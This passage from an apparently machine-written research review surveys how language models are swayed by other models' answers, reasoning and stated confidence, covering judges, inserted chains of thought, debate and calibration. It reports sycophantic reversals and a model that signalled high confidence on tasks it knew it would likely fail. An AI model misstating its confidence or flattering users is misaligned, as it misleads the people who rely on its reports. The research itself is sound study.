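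Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the argument, because the wrong answer is the same in both. The argument did not appear to help, but with 20 puzzles and no reported uncertainty, the difference between 11% and 7% could easily be noise.

The much larger drop in the third version has several possible causes. Avena and colleagues suggest that models find one another's mistakes persuasive because the mistakes have the same style and structure as correct answers. But the third version changed the wrong answer as well as the argument. Models tend to give the same wrong answers, so an answer that misled one strong model is likely to mislead others even without a justification. A typical human mistake may be less likely to mislead them. The experiment had no condition that showed the model's wrong answer without its argument, which would have separated these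 explanations.

It also measured accuracy but did not report how often the models gave the suggested answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from confusion that led to other wrong answers. Explicit reasoning generally helped the models on the original puzzles but gave no clear protection against the suggestions. Such reasoning is evidently not enough if the receiver is prone to the same mistake as the adviser.

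### Copying or following the argument

Neither hypothesis explains all of these results. Copying answers can't by itself explain why a specific rationale made the same wrong answer more persuasive to all three of Hao and colleagues' receivers, or why correct steps led some of Garcia's receivers to the right answer. But arguments can't be all that matters, because "The answer should be C" swayed models more than a full argument for C, and repeating a conclusion worked as well as real reasoning.

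More plausibly, the verdict gives the receiver a candidate answer, and the reasons affect how readily it accepts that answer. Their influence would then depend on how well the receiver can use them. A wrong last line hardly affected Qwen 2.5-32B, which could evidently work from the steps, whereas smaller models relied on that line. DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted most bare verdicts and almost all of the generic text, but a specific wrong rationale still persuaded it in over a third of cases. A receiver that pays attention to reasons is less likely to accept an unsupported answer, but a false argument can still mislead it.

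### Why the results from 2024 and 2026 differ

In 2024, explanations made advice slightly less effective for Llama 2 and Mixtral. In 2026, they made it more effective for all three models that Hao and colleagues tested. One reason may be that the older models had little room to follow advice more often. Llama 2 already followed about 94% of bare verdicts, so an explanation could add at most 6 points but take away many more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed only 20%. Falcon fits this account, since it was the least responsive of the older models to bare verdicts and the only one that explanations made more responsive under the original prompt.

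The explanations also differed. In 2024, Llama 2 had to write a brief defense of every option, however absurd, while GPT-5.4 wrote a plausible case for one wrong answer to each question. Better arguments should persuade more, although Anagnostidis and Bulian found that the adviser's size made little difference within the Llama 2 family. The largest receiver's influence score was 0.918 with the smallest adviser and 0.927 with the largest.

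The receivers' instructions may also have mattered. The older models had to choose an option letter immediately, whereas the prompts that Hao and colleagues publish for their main experiment ask for reasoning before the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can build on the adviser's argument, which could increase both the benefit of a good explanation and the harm from a plausible but false one.

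Finally, the 2026 questions came from cases in which reasoning had already misled GPT-4o, which made a positive effect of explanations more likely. This selection can't be the only reason the studies disagree, because Kim and Khashabi found a positive effect without it. But they also found that the wording of a bare verdict can move adoption from 24% to 85%, a larger change than adding full reasoning produced in the same study. The studies from 2024 and 2026 worded their bare verdicts differently, which may account for part of their disagreement about explanations. Giving current models the 2024 prompts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

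## Telling sound reasoning from fluent error

A false but specific rationale can lead a receiver to a wrong answer, so considering reasons helps only a receiver that can tell good ones from bad. When the receiver's task is to accept or reject answers, its discrimination is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect receiver scores 100 points, while one that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

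*General skepticism* is a reluctance to accept any answer, right or wrong. It can make a judge more accurate without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge that rejects every answer is correct 77% of the time when 23% of the answers are right, and one that accepts every answer is correct 94% of the time when 94% are right. A judge's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were right.

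### Judges that see the reasoning

Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, and it got 23.2% right. Ten judges then assessed its answers with and without its reasoning. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection means only that the judge wasn't sure.

When Qwen3-8B was also the judge, it accepted wrong answers on 38.2% of all items without seeing the reasoning and 65.8% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model from 2025, this share fell from 22.0% to 5.8% with the reasoning. But Claude also rejected more right answers, up from 2.2% to 10.2% of all items. Few of the answers were right, so this was a rise from 9% to 44% of the right answers.

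The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers that each judge accepted, first without the reasoning and then with it. The lower half uses answers and reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model that got 46.4% of the questions right.

| Author of the reasoning | Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 35 → 10 |
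| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 58 → 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 46 → 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 62 → 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 74% → 98% | 23% → 91% | 51 → 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 77 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78% → 98% | 18% → 94% | 61 → 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 80 → 15 |

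Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning to find errors, and one of their examples supports this. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but its reasoning included a note that some sources give 1957 for the first import. The expected answer was 1957, and the strong judges rejected 1958 after reading the reasoning.

Across all the questions, though, Claude mainly became more skeptical. Its accuracy as a judge of Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 76.8%. Its discrimination, the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, fell by 14 points. That difference can shrink just because a judge becomes very strict, but d′, a standard measure designed to separate strictness from discrimination, also fell, from 1.88 to 1.59. The reasoning did make Claude's acceptances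 more reliable, since 69% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 49%.

Claude's strictness also depended on things other than the reasoning. When it saw only answers, it rejected 9% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers but 71% of the larger Qwen3-32B's, on questions from the same benchmark. GPT-4o was much more consistent, and Qwen3-8B's reasoning hardly affected it.

DeepSeek's reasoning misled every judge in the lower half of the table, even though these judges had rejected most of DeepSeek's wrong answers when they saw the answers alone. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong. They didn't measure the quality of the writing separately, so some other property could be responsible, such as how rarely the reasoning expresses doubt. The Qwen3-8B chain about the girl in the Green Day video contains a "maybe" and an "I think",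 which may have warned some judges.

On easy mathematics, the same change in behavior looks like an improvement. Qwen3-8B solved 94.0% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and also judged its own answers. With the reasoning visible, it accepted 99.0% of them, and its judging accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. Accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 94.0%. On 140 harder problems, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 57.9% when the reasoning was visible, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.7% to 90.0%.

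### Irrelevant and false sentences

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues added a few sentences of true but irrelevant general knowledge to Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When these sentences came at the start, the share of answers accepted fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with Qwen3-8B as the judge, from 48.6% to 18.4% with GPT-4o, and from 24.4% to 1.0% with DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect was usually smaller when the sentences came at the end.

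Tu and colleagues describe this as disrupting fluency, but the inserted sentences are themselves fluent, so "disrupting coherence" is more accurate. Changing one of them to say, falsely, that the Earth's year lasts 100 days usually lowered acceptance a little further. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

These reactions show that judges detect when reasoning goes astray, but not that they are good at telling right answers from wrong ones. About 45% of the answers in this experiment were right, so DeepSeek must have rejected nearly all of the right ones. Although a judge might reasonably distrust an adviser that digresses about Mount Everest, the digressions here carried no information about whether the answers were right, because the researchers added them after Qwen3-8B had chosen its answers.

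### Inside the receiver's own thoughts

Tu and colleagues' prompt presents the text to the judges as a model's reasoning about an answer. Researchers can instead insert text into a model's chain of thought, where it looks like the model's own earlier writing. The model then can't consider the track record of a separate adviser. Relying on earlier steps by default is also reasonable, because long reasoning would be impossible if the model had to recheck every line. A model that follows inserted text too readily may still be able to reject the same text when the prompt attributes it to someone else.

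Li and Goyal use *recoverability* to mean resistance to inserted distractions and *guidability* to mean the ability to build on a stronger model's partial solution. Neither is enough alone, since a model that ignored all inserted text would recover perfectly but never benefit from guidance.

The models recovered even less often on programming problems than on mathematics problems, with an average recovery rate of 59.1%. Distracting text did the most harm at the start of the reasoning, before the model had restated the question. Keeping the model's own first paragraph, which usually contains that restatement, raised average recovery in mathematics above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. Many failures therefore seem to come from losing track of the question rather than from misjudging an argument.

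The distracting text was about a different problem, so a model could reject it as off topic without finding any fault in it. A wrong solution to the same problem would be harder to reject. The test therefore measures resistance to distraction better than the ability to tell sound reasoning from unsound.

The guidance results show more directly that models can fail to tell sound reasoning from unsound reasoning. On the problems that were hard for each model, an average of 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the right answer. The models solved only 26.7% of these problems, and Li and Goyal found that they often rejected a right answer they were given and then reasoned to a wrong one.

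In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They started each model's chain of thought with reasoning that the smallest or largest of the five had written about the same problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the largest model's score fell from 89.8% alone to 82.8% when it started from the smallest model's reasoning. The smallest model's score rose from 77.8% alone to 91.2% when it started from the largest model's reasoning.

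Peng and colleagues conclude that models inherit the quality of the reasoning they are given. The gains from strong reasoning support this better than the losses from weak reasoning do. Starting from their own reasoning, the smallest model scored 78.8% and the largest scored 92.4%. Changes of one to three points may be chance, and the weak reasoning lowered two of the other models' scores by only 1.0 and 2.6 points. It lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 3.8 points and the largest model's by 7.0, which are harder to attribute to chance. Even so, the largest model remained five points above the smallest model's own score, so it must have corrected some of the reasoning it was given.

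Strong reasoning helped the models in Peng and colleagues' test far more than it helped most of Li and Goyal's, which could hardly ever solve their problems alone. Even the smallest model Peng and colleagues tested could already solve most of MATH500, and a good start to the reasoning may be enough when a model can almost solve a problem by itself.

### Errors in a partial solution

A pipeline often gives a model partly finished work. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on completing partial solutions to GSM8K problems. The researchers had corrupted these solutions in several ways, using 100 problems for each. In one version, they changed the result of an equation, so that a player who joins nine groups of four other people has played with 15 people instead of 36. In another, they left the correct equation in place and added a false one with the words "The problem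 author thinks".

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with completing the uncorrupted solution.

| Model | Wrong equation | False equation attributed to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −17 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | +2 |
| GPT 5.2 | −7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −6 | −2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4 | −1 |
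| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −4 |
| Average of all 13 | −18 | −3 |

GPT-4o mini usually solves these problems, but in one example it accepts that 42 + 14 is 54 and carries the mistake through to the end. False equations attributed to the author never misled it. This suggests that an error is easier to resist when the text marks it as someone's opinion. However, the models could also see the correct equation when the false one was attributed to the author, but not when the error was unmarked, which could also explain the difference.

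The stronger models mostly recalculated. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right figure in one answer and wrote that the partial solution "had a typo". Mistral Large corrected the same mistake without pointing it out, so someone who read only its answer might not learn that the partial solution contained an error.

Unnecessary additions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. Tu and colleagues' judges did react to irrelevant sentences, but a judge may treat a digression as a sign of poor work, while a model that is solving a problem can ignore it. The additions could also give away the answer. In a problem about Rachel's age, the extra text says that she is 19, which is the solution.

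Changes of unit were harder, with an average loss of 8.6 points. In these cases, the inherited step was mathematically correct but used a different unit, such as seconds instead of minutes. GPT 5.2 lost eight points, slightly more than it lost to wrong equations. Some of these losses may not reflect real mistakes, because many of the questions didn't specify the unit for the answer.

### Training on flawed reasoning

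Ordinary training can pass a weakness in handling inserted reasoning from one model to another. Li and Goyal trained small models on solutions written by three larger models that were about equally good at mathematics. The small models trained on solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, which recovers poorly from distraction, recovered less often than the others, even though the training used only its correct solutions. Training on correct solutions evidently doesn't teach a model how to recover from errors.

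Reinforcement learning then improved recovery by 15.3% to 28.9% and closed the gap with the models taught by the other two teachers. Li and Goyal didn't insert distracting text during this training. They suggest that reinforcement learning helps because the model produces failed attempts of its own and is rewarded for recovering from them.

Peng and colleagues trained models on flawed reasoning. Some of their training requests were harmful, and others sounded dangerous but were harmless. For half of these requests, they started the model's chain of thought with flawed reasoning that favored helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The reward depended on the final response, so the model had to abandon that reasoning to earn it.

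An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe responses to 45% of harmful requests when its thoughts began with flawed reasoning. That rose to 79% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 99% after training that included flawed reasoning. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model's helpfulness score was 90.4 before the training with flawed reasoning and 91.9 afterwards, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 78.0. The model had therefore become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and wasn't simply refusing everything.

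This worked only when the inserted reasoning was flawed. When Peng and colleagues inserted sound reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than with ordinary training, presumably because it could earn the reward by following the reasoning it was given. Inserting flawed reasoning into every harmful request also worked less well than inserting it into only some, because the model then got no practice in starting its reasoning well on its own.

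A model trained only on flawed insertions might learn to oppose whatever text its reasoning begins with. Peng and colleagues' results are some evidence against this. In their trained model, 69% of first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning, well after the inserted text had ended. The model also became safer on requests with no inserted text. But a direct test would need to insert sound reasoning too and check whether the model still used it.

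Peng and colleagues did not include flawed mathematics in the training and leave that to future work. They note that many different lines of reasoning can lead to right or wrong solutions in mathematics, which makes it harder to choose useful flawed examples. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to override bad reasoning about whether to help, but not that they can learn to find the false step in a calculation.

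### Good advocates and good cases

Many disputes have no answer key, so a judge has to compare the arguments for both sides. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, decided who should win. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so an advocate that won much more than half the time must have won because of its arguments rather than the merits of its cases.

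Every judge favored some advocates over others. The more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The gap was usually wider when GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, faced GPT-4o, the least persuasive. The large commercial models that served as judges also significantly preferred one party in 73% to 87% of the cases, regardless of which advocate argued for it.

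A judge that advocates can't sway may be independent, or it may be unable to tell their arguments apart. The choice of advocate affected GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning less than any other judge, though only slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties, GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its decisions, about what tossing a coin would produce, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11%.

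Suttle and Lillis also had each judge decide without hearing any arguments, then gave it a single argument against its decision. GPT-5-nano changed its decision in 82% of cases and GPT-5.1 in under 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11% to 18% of cases when it saw only the argument, but in 55% to 66% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy. That problem disappears when two parties argue, because the judge then has no single user to agree with.

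A preference for certain advocates may be reasonable, since better advocates may make better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had also read a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, taking 51% to 68% of decisions, but only one result was statistically significant on its own. Legal substance therefore seems to matter somewhat, although the experiment can't show how much of an advocate's success comes from style.

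Human opinion doesn't settle the question either. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely more than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did, but only the model judges ranked GPT-4o lowest. The model judges may have marked GPT-4o's arguments down for something the graduates considered unimportant.

### Whether stronger models do better

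More capable models are clearly better at resisting errors in work they can check themselves. A wrong equation in a school problem misled the smallest models more than half the time, but had little or no effect on the best ones. The order among the best models is uncertain, because a difference of a few points in 100 problems could be chance. Aravindan and Kejriwal's estimate of how fast resistance grows with model size is also rough, because they had to guess the sizes of the commercial models.

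AM-Thinking-32B's poor recovery from distraction suggests that size and test scores are less reliable guides on tasks other than checking simple arithmetic. In the legal experiment, the large commercial models were harder to sway with a one-sided argument than most smaller models, but when they were the judges, the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in about two thirds to four fifths of cases.

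The evidence is least encouraging for factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge of DeepSeek's answers when it saw no reasoning, but seeing DeepSeek's reasoning removed most of its advantage over the other judges. A judge can check an addition from the text alone, but it has to recall when Toyota began exporting cars, and confident reasoning adds more claims that it can't look up. A more capable adviser can also write a more convincing defense of its mistakes.

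Current models may be better judges than these results suggest, for two reasons. Tu and colleagues required an immediate verdict, whereas a reasoning model would normally work through the question first and might recall its own answer before accepting the adviser's. The models in these studies also date from early 2026 or earlier. Neither reason guarantees an improvement, since Suttle and Lillis found that more reasoning made some judges less sensitive to the choice of advocate and others more sensitive.

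## The adviser's stated confidence

An adviser can say how sure it is, for example by adding "95%" or "I'm certain" to its answer. A receiver that can't check the reasoning can use this stated confidence to judge the answer. People often treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit that psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. This habit can serve them well. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2010 work by Bahrami and colleagues in which people made better joint decisions when they could tell each other how uncertain they were.

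Other cues can matter more to people than an adviser's confidence. In *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, Bonaccio varied an adviser's expertise, confidence and intentions, and whether other advisers were available. Expertise and intentions most affected how people reacted to the advice. People also reacted worst to missing information when it was about the adviser's expertise or intentions.

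### When confidence deserves weight

Relying on an adviser's stated confidence makes sense if the adviser is right more often when it is more confident. To compare two advisers, a receiver also has to know how accurate each one is at a given level of confidence. An adviser is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right.

Suppose two advisers both say they are 95% sure. One is calibrated and is right 95% of the time when it says this, while the other is overconfident and is right only 60% of the time. A receiver is 75% sure of option B on a two-option question, and everyone's errors are independent. If the calibrated adviser recommends A, the receiver's confidence in B should fall to 14%, so it should switch to A. If the overconfident adviser recommends A instead, the receiver's confidence in B should fall only to 67%,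 so it should keep its answer.

Now suppose that the receiver has no opinion of its own and the two advisers contradict each other. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, give the probability that the first adviser is right when exactly one of them is. If the advisers' probabilities of being right are *p* and *q*, it is

p·(1 − q) / (p·(1 − q) + q·(1 − p))

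If a receiver accepts both advisers' stated confidence of 0.95, it gets a probability of 0.5 that the calibrated adviser is right, so it can only guess between them. If it uses their true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.60, that probability rises to 0.93.

If the two advisers agree, the corresponding formula is p·q / (p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)). It gives 99.7% with their stated confidence and 96.6% with their true accuracies. Both figures are too high if the advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right) by a discount that they fit to earlier answers. A discount of 0.8, for example, would lower 96.6% to 93.6%.

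A receiver often won't know which kind of adviser it has. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, it should treat "95%" as 77.5%, just enough to make it give up B. Suppose it then learns that this adviser was wrong on an earlier question after saying 95%. The overconfident adviser makes such mistakes eight times as often as the calibrated one, so the receiver should now treat "95%" as about 64% and keep B. Even a single confident error should therefore reduce an adviser's influence. But a model that reads only one message has no record of earlier errors unless the system supplies it.

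### Scores that barely separate right from wrong

Many models' confidence meets neither condition. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds. In the first round, each copy gave an answer, a short rationale and a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the later rounds, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, scores and rationales and revised its own response. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU.

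On GSM-Hard, copies of Ministral 3 8B ended the debate with a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 14.4%. Mean confidence was only 1.9 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a receiver would have had little basis for correcting the overconfidence.

The table shows this gap between right and wrong answers after the third round. It includes two comparison conditions, one in which the copies revised their answers without seeing any peers and one in which they read rationales about unrelated problems.

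| Benchmark and model | Mean confidence after debate | Accuracy after debate | Gap, no peers | Gap, debate | Gap, unrelated rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9% | 56.1% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 98.1% | 14.4% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 36.9% | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
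| MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 98.9% | 59.0% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7% | 43.8% | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In every row, the gap was smaller after debate than after revising alone, so debate made confidence an even weaker sign of correctness. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to sycophancy, which they think raises confidence whether or not an answer is right. The last column casts doubt on that explanation. Unrelated rationales narrowed the gap by 2.3 points on average, compared with 2.2 for debate, even though they contained no answer to the problem for a copy to defer to. Reading a lot of other text may be enough to make confidence scores less informative.

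The confidence scores already predicted correctness poorly before the debate began. In the first round, the correlation was 0.17 for Ministral, 0.08 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Between 78% and 96% of the scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten copies reported the same confidence, so a receiver couldn't have used the scores to choose between them.

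Larger reasoning models can have the same problem. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had Qwen3-32B debate a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The models were generally as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and neither reported confidence below 60%. They had been prompted to be confident, which probably raised the scores. They were less confident on the harder types of question, so the scores gave some indication of difficulty.

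Confidence is more useful in some other groups of models. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), whose experiments include the newer GPT-5.4 Mini, finds that more confident agents clearly tend to be more competent. It also finds that an agent's influence seems to depend partly on how confident the other agents think it is. Where both findings hold, the confidence heuristic should help.

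An adviser may misreport its confidence even when it knows its chances of success. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies people who delegate tasks to an AI agent. In one experiment, the researchers told a language model its true probability of success on each task and let it choose what confidence to signal. The model signaled high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true probability was low. An adviser with no stake in being chosen might be more honest.

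### How a score reaches the receiver

A system that shares confidence between models has to obtain a score, usually calibrates it, and passes it on. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) compares several ways of doing this in debates between two models.

One score uses the probabilities that the adviser assigned to the tokens of its final answer. Lin and Hooi multiply these probabilities and take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens, so that long answers don't automatically get low scores. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their product is 0.54 and the score is its square root, 0.73. This measures how likely the model was to write those tokens, which isn't the same as the probability that the answer is right. Elahi and colleagues also correct for answers that a model tends to give whatever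 the question, by comparing the answer's log-probability with its log-probability after a prompt with no content.

The other way to get an adviser's confidence is to ask for it. Lin and Hooi ask for a number from 0 to 100 after the reasoning and answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models instead choose from ten phrases, each with a stated range, such as "Highly likely" for probabilities from 0.8 to 0.9. Asking works with any model, including those on commercial services that don't reveal token probabilities.

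To calibrate the scores, Lin and Hooi collect answers to questions set aside for this purpose and check which are right. *Platt scaling* then fits an S-shaped curve that converts a raw score *s* into a probability:

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(A·s + B))

*A* and *B* are fitted to the adviser's record. For the overconfident adviser in the earlier example, A = 4 and B = −3.4 would turn a score of 0.95 into 0.60. *Histogram binning* instead sorts the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its range. Both methods need questions with known answers, and a curve fitted to one subject may not suit another.

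As long as *A* is positive, Platt scaling never changes the order of one adviser's scores, so if the raw scores don't help a receiver tell that adviser's right answers from its wrong ones, the scaled scores won't either. It can still put different advisers on the same scale. Ministral's 98% would become about 14% for almost every GSM-Hard answer, which is more accurate but hardly more useful for picking out the right answers.

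The simplest way to pass on a score is to write it in the prompt. Lin and Hooi add a line with the calibrated confidence after each adviser's reasoning and answer, and tell the receiver to take special note of these scores and examine answers with low confidence more closely. *DebUnc* (2024) tests changing the receiver's attention directly, so that it draws more on tokens from confident advisers. This worked better than writing the confidence in the prompt, but it requires access to the model's code. Elahi and colleagues use a formula to combine the models' answers and scores, rather than leaving the final decision to the receiver.

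### What shared confidence changes in debate

Lin and Hooi paired GPT-4o mini with either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, in debates on four benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Sharing confidence raised the accuracy of the final answer in nearly every setting. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini and Llama were 78.3% accurate when they debated without confidence scores and 83.3% accurate when they shared calibrated token probabilities as confidence scores.

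Part of this gain comes from how the system picks an answer when two models still disagree at the end. It takes the more confident model's answer if it has scores and chooses at random otherwise. The accuracy of each model's own final answer better measures how much the scores helped the receivers. With Platt scaling, that accuracy rose by about three points on average, whether the scores came from token probabilities or from asking the models. The extra instructions in the prompt may have contributed to this rise.

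The results are less favorable when compared with a single model. Llama alone scored 82.0% on MMLU, so the debate without scores lowered accuracy, and adding scores did little more than restore it. On BIGGSM, a set of difficult calculations, Phi-4 scored 76.0% alone, 69.3% after an ordinary debate with GPT-4o mini, and at best 74.8% after a debate with token-probability scores.

Calibration accounted for part of the improvement. Averaged over the eight combinations of partner and benchmark, raw token probabilities raised final-answer accuracy by 1.7 points over debate without scores, and Platt scaling added another 1.6. For scores that the models stated themselves, the gains were 2.4 and 1.2 points. On some benchmarks, however, raw scores did as well as calibrated ones or slightly better. Histogram binning was unreliable. When it was applied to stated scores, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 scored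 67.5% on BIGGSM, lower than in debate without scores.

Lin and Hooi also measured how often the model with the right answer had the higher score when the two disagreed. For GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, the rate before the debate was 61% with raw token probabilities and 67% with Platt scaling. After the first round, the rates were 27% and 57%, so a receiver that followed the higher raw score at that point would usually have picked the wrong answer. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that debate made the scores worse, because the models may have settled the easier disagreements first.

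Zhu and colleagues argue that good confidence scores aren't enough, because a receiver may ignore them or respond to them badly, so they train models both to express confidence and to use it. Each agent gives an answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to whether the answer is right. The score is rescaled to a probability *w*, and the reward for confidence is proportional to log(w) for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one.

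An agent earns the highest average reward by reporting its actual chance of being right. For example, an agent that is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 × log(0.95) + 0.4 × log(0.05), or about −1.23, if it always reports 0.95, but −0.67 if it reports 0.60. The training also rewards right answers in the debate, where each agent sees the others' confidence scores. An agent can earn more of this reward by learning when to rely on a confident peer.

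Zhu and colleagues support the idea with a proof about a simplified debate between identical agents. If the agents count all answers equally, their average belief in the right answer is expected to stay the same from one round to the next. If they give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, that average is expected to rise. For this to work, the agents' confidence scores must track correctness, but they don't have to be calibrated, because identical agents use the same scale. The scores in *The Cost of Consensus* barely tracked correctness.

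The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the models that scored poorly without training in that study. To separate the effect of confidence from that of training in general, Zhu and colleagues trained other copies to combine the agents' answers without rewarding them for accurate confidence. When both versions started from deliberately varied answers, the version with confidence was more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. The comparisons overlap, since some use subsets of the same benchmark. When only the version without confidence started from varied answers, the version with confidence was more accurate in 11 of the 16, so the paper's claim that it did better on every dataset is too strong.

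These results show that training with confidence helps somewhat, but they don't show how the agents use the scores. The reward could also have improved the agents' own reasoning by teaching them to notice when they are unsure. Randomly swapping the scores between agents during a debate would test whether the agents rely on them. If they do, their accuracy should fall.

### Numbers and wording

An adviser also conveys confidence through its choice of words. A rationale full of "clearly" and "must" sounds surer than one that says "probably", even if both end with the same number. People can also hear or see how confident someone is, but a model that reads text has only the words and any score attached to them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models rate how confident a sentence sounds from 0 to 100, based only on its wording and not on whether it is true.

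When an adviser states its confidence alongside an argument, it is hard to tell which of the two persuades the model. Vamosi and Forkert found that models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent was more confident, but they point out that the confident opponents may have had better arguments. The models could resist a confident adviser, since the debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. Anagnostidis and Bulian tested older models and found that the adviser's stated confidence had only a small effect.

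*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) varied only the words around the adviser's number. Eight models with up to 9 billion parameters judged how likely 45 claims, such as "bats are blind", were to be true. Each model saw an earlier estimate presented as its own, then an estimate without reasons from another participant, the adviser. The adviser either stated the number plainly, said "I'm certain about this one", or said "I'm just guessing here". A fourth, neutral version was as long as the "guessing" version, to check whether length alone had an effect.

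The wording changed how much weight most of the models gave to the number. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents exchanging estimates of four claims. With the responses of Qwen2.5-7B, the average belief ended at 0.76 with the plain wording and 0.73 with the long neutral wording, so length made little difference for this model. The assertive and hedged wordings lowered the average almost equally, to 0.48 and 0.49, which isn't what one would expect if the model simply trusted confident speakers more. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average was 0.45 with the plain wording, and the assertive wording lowered it to 0.30 while the hedged wording raised it to 0.61.

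These final averages don't show whether the agents gave assertive advice more weight, because small shifts in a model's belief build up over 30 simulated rounds. The advisers also gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether an assertive rationale persuades a model more than a hedged one with the same content.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I am confident that" or expressions of doubt to existing answers, which people then edited to sound natural. The same method could be applied to right and wrong rationales to test how a model responds to an adviser's tone, keeping the steps and any attached score fixed. If the model followed the assertive versions more often, whether or not they were right, it would be responding to a tone that any adviser can adopt.

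## Who the adviser is said to be

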